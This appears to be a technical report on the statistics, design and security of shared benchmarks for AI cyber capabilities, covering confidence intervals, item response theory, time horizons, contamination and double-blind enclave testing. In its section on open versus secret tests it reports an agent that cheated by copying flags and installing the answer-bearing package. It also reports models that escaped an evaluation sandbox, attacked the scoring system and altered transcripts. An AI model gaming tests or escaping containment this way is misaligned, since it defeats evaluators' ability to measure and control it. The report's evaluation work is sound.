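Suppose the publisher leaves out the token budget and the network rule. Laboratory A tests model X with 5 million tokens and access only to the approved list of sites, and reports 2 successes in 10 attempts. Laboratory B tests model Y with 50 million tokens and unrestricted internet access, and reports 8 in 10. Both laboratories have followed the specification, and model Y looks four times as successful.

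Now suppose someone runs model X under all four combinations of these settings:

| Model X | Approved sites only | Unrestricted internet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 50 million tokens | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Under laboratory B's conditions, models X and Y do equally well. Model Y could even be weaker, if it would have succeeded only once under laboratory A's conditions. Restoring just one of the missing fields wouldn't solve the problem. Even if both laboratories used 50 million tokens, model X would get 5 of 10 with the approved sites and 8 of 10 with the whole internet, and some of the extra successes might come from finding a published solution.

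The scores would be comparable only if both laboratories used the same settings. If the laboratories used different settings but recorded them, readers would at least know not to compare the scores.

Some laboratories won't be able to meet every requirement. A university, for example, may have no agreement with a developer for access to a model without safeguards. It can still run LEDGER-01 on the public version and compare its result with those that other laboratories obtained with safeguards on. If it also has to use a different scaffold, it should record the difference, and rankings should exclude the result.

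## Scoring the results and stating the uncertainty

On The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Two equally capable models could easily get these results. A model with a true success rate of 45% would succeed six or more times in about a quarter of 10-attempt tests, and three or fewer times in about another quarter.

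A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true success rate. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of experiments. For a small number of runs, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The table applies the formula to several results on UK AISI's ranges, including one for Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that the institute tested jointly with NIST.

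| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones, 1 of 10 | 10% | 2–40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy, 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |

The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give GPT-6.2 Astra an interval of 100% to 100%, but twelve successful runs can't establish that it never fails.

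Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is real, so it's better to test the difference directly. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the models were equally good, chance would split those nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test. The same calculation applies to the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, since the earlier one also succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower is separate evidence that it is stronger. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Kimi K3 and a model that succeeded in 7 of 10 runs only about 2% of the time.

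To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 30%, an evaluator needs about 42 runs of each model. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $85 per run, that comes to about $3,600 per model, which a government laboratory can afford.

Counting completed steps also helps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. But the steps in one run depend on each other, because a model that gets stuck at step 10 also misses steps 11 to 32. Ten runs of a 32-step range therefore provide only ten independent observations, and an evaluator who treats all 320 steps as independent will report an interval that is much too narrow.

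### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

These intervals describe how often a model would succeed in repeated attacks on the same network, not how well it would do on a different one.

In February 2026, NIST published a method for separating these questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of test items, and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. The best estimate of both may be the same percentage, but they need different error bars.

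Suppose a benchmark has T tasks and each model gets K attempts at each task. Let W be the average variance between attempts at the same task, and B the variance between the success rates of different tasks. Then the squared standard errors are:

Benchmark accuracy: W / TK

Generalised accuracy: B / T + W / TK

The extra term, B / T, is there because the designers could have chosen other tasks. Two models could each score 50% on a benchmark of 40 tasks with ten attempts per task. Model A always solves half the tasks and never solves the others, while model B has a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task.

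| | 95% margin, benchmark accuracy | 95% margin, generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 points | ±15 points |
| Model B | ±5 points | ±5 points |

Model A would get exactly 50% every time on these 40 tasks, but it might have scored 38% or 62% on a different 40. More attempts at the same tasks would narrow model B's margins but not model A's, which would narrow only with more tasks.

The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy affects which claims an evaluator can make. In NIST's *New Report*, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but not in generalised accuracy. An evaluator could say that one model did better on those questions, but not that it would do better on questions of that kind. NIST also found that a common shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores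 by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

Most officials who read a cyber score want generalised accuracy, because they care about hacking in general and not about the 40 puzzles in Cybench. A single cyber range can't provide it, because with T = 1 nobody can estimate how much success varies from one network to another. GPT-6.2 Astra's interval of 76–100% therefore applies only to Zero Energy.

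### The mixed model

NIST AI 800-3 recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, a standard technique in other fields that AI evaluators rarely use. In its basic form, the model looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = model effect + task effect

The left side is the log-odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance gives odds of 3 to 1. Taking the logarithm turns the odds into a number that can be positive or negative. Each AI model has an effect that represents its ability, and each task has an effect that is higher for easier tasks. The statistical model is "mixed" because it estimates each AI model's effect individually but treats the task effects as random draws from a wider population of tasks.

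Suppose one AI model has an effect of 0.5 and another has an effect of 1.5. On a hard task with an effect of −1.5, their log-odds of success are −1 and 0, which correspond to success rates of 26.9% and 50%. On an easy task with an effect of 1, the rates are 81.8% and 92.4%. The success rates differ by about 23 percentage points on the hard task and 11 on the easy one. Comparing raw percentages from an easy benchmark and a hard one would hide the fact that the ability gap is the same on both.

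Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 advanced language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). The mixed model gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower intervals, so evaluators could get the same precision from fewer tests if the mixed model's assumptions hold.

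The method also estimates the difficulty of each task. On GPQA-Diamond, these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Irregular's predicted difficulty bands for live targets had a similar problem, which suggests that a cyber benchmark should estimate difficulty from results instead of relying on experts' labels alone.

Another use is to separate variation between tasks from inconsistency on the same task. A group of models averaged about 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading tables and one about formal logic. Repeated attempts at the same question gave more consistent results for the table questions than for the logic questions. A reader who saw only the averages would miss this difference.

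None of the three benchmarks tests cyber ability. For the method to transfer, at least five things have to hold:

- The tasks have to resemble a sample from some population that the designers can describe. ExploitBench's 41 flaws all come from Chrome's V8 software, so they could support a claim about V8 but not about hacking in general.
- Related tasks can't count as independent. If five tasks use the same trick, a model that knows it will solve all five, so the analysis needs an extra effect for each family of tasks.
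- Attempts have to take place under the same conditions, including the token budget.
- The tasks have to include some that the best models fail. When a model solves everything, as GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench, the data set no upper limit on its ability.
- One number has to describe each model's ability reasonably well, so that a model that is better on one kind of task is usually better on the others.

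The last condition may be the hardest to meet. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, with standard errors of about 1 point. If a single ability explained both models' results, that gap would imply a score of roughly 80% for Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive, a set of capture-the-flag tasks on which GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Mythos Preview scored only 66%, so its strength seems to be concentrated in exploiting flaws.

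How models compare can depend on the task, which evaluators call an interaction between model and task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends checking whether an apparent difference between agents is really such an interaction, because rankings can change with the sample of tasks. A shared cyber benchmark could estimate separately how well agents exploit flaws, attack networks and evade detection, but it would need enough tasks of each kind.

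CAISI was already using a model closely related to the mixed model for cyber. Its scale combines results from ExploitBench, CTF-Archive, Cybench and CVE-Bench using item response theory, a method developed in school testing to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. CAISI's version gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the log-odds of success are ability minus difficulty. An increase of 400 points on the scale multiplies the odds by ten. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task has odds of 1 to 4, so a model 400 points higher would have odds of 10 to 4, or a 71% chance.

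The scale lets CAISI compare models that didn't take all the same tests, but gaps in the data still make the scores less certain. Kimi K3 has a wider interval than the other models because the joint evaluation estimated its cyber ability from ExploitBench alone. For another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI ran only some of the CTF-Archive tasks and used the statistical model to fill in the rest, which gave a score of 32%. This saves money, and CAISI labels the figure as an estimate. Anyone who copies it into another chart should keep the label, because the score depends on the one-number assumption as well as on the tasks CAISI ran.

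Item response theory may also be unreliable when applied to AI benchmarks. School tests involve thousands of students and perhaps 50 questions, whereas AI benchmarks often involve a few dozen models and thousands of questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of data and settings based on six AI benchmarks. They found that the traditional ways of fitting an item response model could become impractical on large benchmarks, and that faster methods could give unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or when their abilities weren't normally distributed. Cyber benchmarks are likely to have both problems, since a few leading models are far ahead of the rest.

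### Time horizons

A score of 1,200 points or 60% means little to an official who doesn't know the tasks. A time horizon instead expresses a model's ability in terms of human work. It is the length of task the model can complete with a given chance of success, where length is the time a human expert would take.

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI agents, developed the best-known version for software tasks. Evaluators time experts on each task or estimate how long they would take, run the AI model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of success against human time. METR (2026) gives the formula as:

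p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. The equation resembles the one in item response theory, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) bases a task's difficulty on human working time, not on how often AI models solve it.

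The 80% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 80%, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If β is 0.6, success falls more gradually and the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon but very different 80% horizons.

UK AISI uses the 80% level for its set of short cyber tasks. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, would succeed 80% of the time on similar tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The horizon measures difficulty by how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model works, and agents are often faster.

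In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. This revision raises the implied yearly growth in the horizon from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9.

The faster estimate doesn't depend on any single model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. Other groups got similar results with different tasks. UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, and Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security experts, found 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This agreement is good evidence of rapid growth, although all three groups used much the same method and would share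 its flaws. UK AISI's trend probably understates how fast the best achievable performance is growing, because its token limit holds back newer models more than older ones.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of UK AISI's trends predicted, and the method stopped giving useful upper limits. An evaluator needs tasks that the model sometimes fails to locate the task length at which success drops to 80%. Mythos Preview never failed any of UK AISI's six longest tasks. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once the institute removed the token limit. The curve is therefore mostly guesswork beyond 12 hours, the length of the longest task, and the data would barely distinguish a true horizon of a day from one of a week.

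METR has run into the same ceiling, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Near the ceiling, better results on very short tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. The occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which extended it further into the range where there was little data.

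Excluding publicly available tasks, another reasonable choice, reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about seven hours, mainly because it had done very well on a handful of them. The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that about 80% of individual experts' times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. It considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

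A shared benchmark should still report time horizons, because they are easy to understand and can show a trend over several years, but it should also publish the success rate for each range of task lengths next to them. When a model solves nearly all the longest tasks, the benchmark should report only a lower limit for its time horizon, such as "more than eight hours", and leave that model out of any calculation of the doubling time.

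### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A 50% time horizon of two hours could mean that a model always solves half of the tasks that take people two hours, or that it has a 50% chance of solving each one. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest.

The distinction is important when a user can try more than once. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, there are two very different ways to describe k attempts:

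- The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k.
- The chance of succeeding every time, which they call pass^k, is p^k.

A model with a 60% success rate on The Last Ones would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 22% chance of succeeding in all three. For a model with a 30% success rate, the chances would be 66% and 3%.

An attacker may need only one success, so a criminal who can attack hundreds of companies, or retry the same one, can tolerate a model that usually fails. A company that uses AI to patch its software without supervision needs a model that comes much closer to succeeding every time, because one bad patch could take down its systems. A single score can therefore understate a model's usefulness for attack and overstate its usefulness for defence. But a failed attack may alert the victim, and a defender who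 searches for flaws can also keep trying.

An evaluator has to record how often a model succeeded on each task, because an average score isn't enough to calculate pass@k. Models A and B from the earlier example both score 50%. With ten attempts per task, model A still solves only half the tasks at least once, while model B solves 99.9% of them. If a task counts only when the model succeeds on all ten attempts, model A still scores 50% and model B scores 0.1%.

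Ten attempts are also weak evidence of whether a model can succeed every time. Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, and if its true success rate is between 31% and 83%, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is between 3% and 58%.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, argues that reliability should be a separate goal of an evaluation, alongside accuracy. An agent that succeeds on a task 70% of the time can't do that task reliably. AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on running benchmarks, treats the number of attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they use five per task in their own work.

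They divide reliability into four parts. Consistency means getting the same result on repeated attempts, and robustness means coping with small changes, such as reworded instructions. Predictability means the agent can tell when it is likely to fail. Safety, in their narrow sense, means failures don't do much damage. Consistency and robustness are probably the most useful for an attack benchmark, while a buyer of defensive tools needs all four.

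Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the research behind the comment, measure the consistency of results with a formula:

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task contributes 1 if the agent always or never solves it, 0 if the agent solves it half the time, and only 0.16 if the agent solves it 70% of the time. Model A's true consistency would be 1 and model B's would be 0, even though they have the same accuracy.

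The formula gives a perfect 1 to an agent that fails every task, so laboratories have to publish the success rate alongside the score. The score also depends on the number of attempts. Model B would average 0.2 with five attempts per task and 0.1 with ten, because chance makes its results look more one-sided in a small sample. Laboratories sharing a benchmark therefore have to use the same number of attempts or correct for the difference.

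Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of customer service. Overall reliability improved only slightly over that period, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

These results may not apply to hacking. Neither benchmark tests it, the study ran each with only one scaffold, and its newest models were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy suggest that a newer model can be very consistent on at least one difficult cyber task, so officials shouldn't count on unreliability to limit what attackers can do with AI.

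### Putting two versions on one scale

Cyber benchmarks need new tasks regularly, but a new version makes old scores hard to interpret. If the new tasks are harder, a better model may get a lower percentage. School testing has long solved this kind of problem by placing results from different sets of questions on one scale so that, according to Smarter Balanced's *Chapter 2 Reliability, Precision, and Errors of Measurement*, students of equal ability get the same results whichever questions they answer.

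One way to do this is with anchor tasks, which appear unchanged in both versions. Suppose version 1 of a benchmark has 50 tasks. Version 2 keeps 20 of them as anchors and replaces the other 30 with harder ones. A laboratory tested model X on version 1 last year and tests model Y on version 2 this year, with the same budget and scaffold:

| | 20 anchor tasks | 30 other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
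| Model X, version 1 | 10 solved | 20 solved | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Model Y, version 2 | 15 solved | 10 solved | 25 of 50 (50%) |

Model Y did better than model X on the tasks that both attempted, even though its total was worse. On those tasks, model X's odds of success were 1 to 1 and model Y's were 3 to 1, or three times as high. Model X's odds on the whole of version 1 were 30 to 20, or 1.5 to 1. Tripling those odds gives 4.5 to 1, so model Y would probably have scored about 82% on version 1. On CAISI's scale, tripling the odds adds about 190 points.

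This shortcut treats the tasks in version 1 as about equally difficult. A proper analysis would estimate each task's difficulty, as in item response theory, and use the anchors to put the two sets of estimates on the same scale.

The estimate of 82% is also very uncertain. With one attempt at each of 20 anchors, a rough 95% interval for model Y's score on version 1 runs from 54% to 94%. Ten attempts per anchor, with the same success rates, would narrow it to about 75–87%, but that range still doesn't account for chance in the choice of anchors. A benchmark's publisher should therefore choose anchors that cover all the main skills and difficulty levels, and ask laboratories to run them more often than the other tasks.

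Anchors stop working if they change in any way that affects the score, such as a different token budget or a bug fix. They also stop working if model Y solves all of them, because its odds of success are then infinite. They fail too if its training data included the answers, because the link would then overestimate its ability on the whole benchmark.

Results can change a lot between two versions of a test, even when the versions share many tasks. In January 2026, METR expanded its test from 170 to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. METR (2026) then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR had also moved to UK AISI's Inspect software, but it attributes most of the change to the new tasks and to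 random variation between runs.

Someone who compared an old score for GPT-4 with a new one for GPT-5 would have mistaken part of this change for progress. METR avoided that by testing some of the same models on both versions. A shared benchmark should likewise use a few anchor models as well as anchor tasks. Open-weight models are the safest choice, because a developer can withdraw a model that only it hosts. METR gives this as one reason it couldn't retest all the older models.

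Two benchmarks with no tasks in common can still be linked by testing the same models on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 179 models to put 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Its formula resembles the one for time horizons, with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. Such a scale has no natural zero, so the paper set one benchmark's difficulty to zero and measured everything else relative to it.

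The method needs only published scores, but it again assumes that one number can describe a model. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that involved images. A link between a cyber benchmark and a general one could fail in the same way if a developer had trained its model specifically for security work. Anchor tasks are a safer basis for a cyber standard because both models have attempted the same problems.

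Anchors work across laboratories only if each laboratory shares its result for every task and attempt, not just the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues for publishing such records, which researchers can also use to find faulty tasks and check whether a benchmark measures a single ability. The records don't have to reveal the tasks, because a permanent identifier, the number of attempts and the number of successes for each task would be enough to calculate most of the statistics in this section, including the link between models X and Y.

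## Keeping the test material secret, current and hard enough

A cyber benchmark becomes less useful as it ages. Its answers get into training data, the software flaws its tasks use become public or get patched, and eventually the best models solve every task. Whoever runs a shared benchmark has to notice these problems and replace tasks before the scores become misleading.

### Three ways a benchmark decays

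When a benchmark's answers are in a model's training data (contamination), the model can succeed by remembering them. The score alone doesn't reveal this, but a comparison with new tasks can. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested agents built from three models and two scaffolds on 180 capture-the-flag tasks from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. They then entered the same agents in five live competitions in 2025 with previously unpublished tasks. The agents solved an average of 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the new ones.

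The old tasks may also have been easier, although a coarse community rating suggests that the two groups of competitions were about equally hard. When Lee and colleagues told two of the models to rely on reasoning and not on anything they remembered about the task, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. Chance could explain that drop, and the instruction may also have discouraged the models from using legitimate knowledge. The three models ranked in the same order on old and new tasks. If that holds more widely, contamination does less harm to a ranking than to a comparison with a fixed threshold.

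Contamination doesn't always have a large effect. *CyberGym*, whose tasks come from public software projects, checked for it and found limited impact. But developers can't easily rule contamination out. *MiST* (2026), which describes how to train language models for security work, removed about 3.8% of its training samples because they overlapped with benchmarks. Its filters catch copied or lightly edited text but can miss paraphrases.

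Keeping a task secret may not help if it uses a real flaw that was already public. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, argue that such a task is contaminated from the day it is created. Irregular notes that the task can still measure real skill, since the model may have to build the program and adapt an attack to it, but it no longer measures whether the model could have discovered the flaw.

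Evaluators can detect this problem by sorting the results by date. If a model's training data ends in June, and it solves 60% of the flaws published before June but only 35% of equally hard ones published later, it has probably learned about some of the older ones. If the target software updates itself, however, patches will block attacks that used to work, and every model's score will drop at once. Evaluators can prevent this by freezing the software, as Irregular does with its dated snapshots, but then the scores apply to a version that fewer and fewer people use.

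Saturation shows up as a cluster of models at the top. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure it with an index that compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference. S is close to 1 when the top models are indistinguishable and close to 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 language benchmarks they studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they count as high. Benchmarks tended to be more saturated if they were older and less saturated if they had more test items.

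The index is better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding when to retire one. Its standard error uses the square root of the number of tasks, instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For a benchmark with 100 tasks and scores of 98% and 94%, S is 0.81 with the square root and 0.12 with the full number. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number for all 60 benchmarks, the benchmarks' ranking hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five saturation bands.

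Cyber benchmarks can saturate within months. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored 57% on ExploitBench, and by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. A benchmark can also saturate below 100% if the remaining tasks are faulty, as the security company depthfirst argues about the standard version of CyberGym in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. Saturation can hide important differences between models, too. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that some people thought GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview partly because many of the first benchmarks comparing them were nearly saturated, which hid Mythos Preview's lead in developing exploits.

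Developers respond by changing benchmarks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it reported results on five cyber benchmarks, including two that were new to its reports, and no longer included Cybench. A developer can change its own selection at any time, but replacing a shared benchmark requires every laboratory to switch at the same time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that each replacement requires resources to write the tasks, persuade people to adopt them and standardise the test again.

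### How NIST tests with hidden data

NIST has decades of experience with tests whose answers developers can't see in advance. In its Text Retrieval Conference, which began in 1992, NIST gives participants a collection of documents and a list of search requests. Participants run their search systems and send back ranked lists of results. NIST pools the top documents from those lists, and human assessors judge which ones are relevant. Participants can't train on the answers because the assessors don't produce them until the results are in. NIST later releases the judgements so that other researchers can reuse the collection.

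NIST tests face recognition software on sequestered data, which is test material that the evaluator withholds from developers and the public. Developers send NIST compiled software that follows a published interface, and NIST runs it on its own computers and tells them their error rates. The test photographs include images from visa applications and police records, which NIST couldn't publish anyway for privacy reasons.

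NIST also limits how often developers can submit face recognition software, and a cyber benchmark would need a similar rule. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which an AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. If 27 equally good versions each had a 50% chance of solving each of 60 secret tasks, the luckiest would score about 63%, even if the developer had never seen a task.

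PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that on 27 July 2026 NIST announced a programme that applies the same principle to AI more broadly. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. All three require models to analyse images, and none tests cyber ability.

Organisations can take part in two ways, according to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026). Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST measures how well leading models perform the task. Model providers submit a model that works with NIST's interface. NIST tests models in the order they arrive and publishes their scores, with the uncertainty in each, on a leaderboard. Participation is voluntary. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both models and data as controlled unclassified information,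 the US government's category for material that is sensitive but not classified.

The programme started with results from one model and will accept very few others in its first phase. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests. A data provider could propose a cyber task, and a set of questions would probably be the easiest kind to add. A cyber range would be much harder, because NIST would have to run an isolated network for hours and keep the model inside it. The programme's protections also wouldn't be enough for classified material, and agencies disagree about how much of cyber testing to classify.

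### DualChem and joint work on sensitive tests

NIST's AI centre has also started to build hidden tests with Scale AI, under a partnership formed in February 2025. The first benchmark from the partnership, DualChem, appeared after the centre took the name CAISSI and covers chemistry, not cyber. Its 600 questions cover knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to carry out a chemical process that could produce either a useful material or a dangerous one.

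According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts selected the benchmark's questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use.

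A cyber benchmark could copy this division of labour. The government chose the subject, contributed its knowledge of the risks and still makes the policy decisions, while Scale did most of the building. Scale says it could repeat the process in any other field. A cyber version would need working computer systems as well as questions, so it would take more effort to build and maintain. Scale also works for private companies, so the agreement should specify which of its staff can see the tasks.

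Scale kept the questions private so that models couldn't have seen them. But an evaluator who tests 30 models through their developers' servers sends the questions to those servers and has to trust each developer not to keep them.

### Keeping both the model and the questions private

Alternatively, the developer can give the evaluator a copy of the model, as face recognition companies do with their software, but few AI companies will do that with their most valuable models. In March 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for working with data its owner doesn't want to share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study ways to run evaluations when the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The findings are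 meant to inform voluntary standards.

OpenMined's software, PySyft, relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. A test works roughly like this:

1. The developer or the evaluator rents a computer with an enclave.
2. The processor produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. Both sides check that it matches the software they agreed to use.
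3. Both sides send their code to the enclave. They can hide parts of it from each other, but the hidden parts can use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted.
5. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

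*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute. The trial used an old public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins. The process took 28 minutes, of which moving the data and running the test took 71 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

The first test with real secrets followed in 2026, without CAISSI's involvement. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the research institute AVERI tested it with prompts that no model had processed before, some of them about cyberattacks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or responses, and that the evaluators couldn't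 see the model.

AVERI still had to trust Google more than the design intends. An enclave protects both sides as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them, but here Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and helped verify the fingerprint. Some of Google's code also stayed hidden without going through the approved list, and AVERI accepted this. A government evaluator could reduce the problem by using a different cloud provider.

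Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the double-blind method could be especially valuable in cybersecurity. Their pilot doesn't show that it would work for a cyber range, where an agent has to exchange thousands of messages with a simulated network. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which ran on a single chip and only had to answer prompts, while the largest models need many connected chips. For a cyber range, the evaluator would also have to put the simulated network inside the protected system or connect it through an approved channel, which could leak information. For now, the method is ready for trials with cyber question sets.

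### The case for open tests and the case for secret ones

Outsiders can find mistakes in an open test. While preparing their experiment, Lee and colleagues found problems in 26 tasks from a well-known public set, including missing files and tasks in the wrong category. If the set had been secret, a model that failed those tasks might have looked less capable than it was, and its developer couldn't have shown why. Open tests also let universities and small companies measure models without permission and check the official results.

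But agents can also find the answers to an open test. When Lee and colleagues gave one agent a web search tool, its success rate on the old tasks rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. On one task, it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags.

Publishing a test could also help attackers. The danger is small for a task based on a flaw that has been public and patched for years. It is larger for a realistic network with a complete solution, which criminals could use to train people or AI agents. It is largest for a flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

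Keeping test items secret protects a benchmark less than it seems to. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, although only 4 of the 60 they studied were private. This makes sense because hiding the questions doesn't stop models from getting better. Angulo and colleagues argue that a hidden test set prevents only one of five kinds of contamination, in which test items get into the training data. A model can still have learned from the documents behind a task, from events after the task was created, or from many similar tasks. It can also find the answer during the test.

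In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment during a cyber evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first said that the models had reached an answer key, but independent investigators concluded that the models were attacking the scoring system. The investigators also found altered transcripts. Evaluators should therefore keep answers and scoring software on a separate system, and store a second copy of the logs where the model can't change it.

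### A public practice set and a secret test set

Benchmark operators can combine the advantages of both approaches by publishing the rules and some of the tasks, and keeping the rest secret:

| Material | Who can see it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and scoring rules | Everyone | Lets anyone criticise the method or build a compatible test |
| Practice tasks | Everyone | Lets laboratories check their set-up and small ones compare models |
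| Current test tasks | Approved laboratories and a few independent reviewers | Provides the official scores |
| Reserve tasks | The operator and the reviewers | Replaces tasks that leak or become too old |

AILuminate, a safety benchmark, already works much like this. MLCommons, the industry group behind it, has published 1,200 sample prompts, while the full benchmark uses more than 24,000. AVERI's test used prompts from a reserve.

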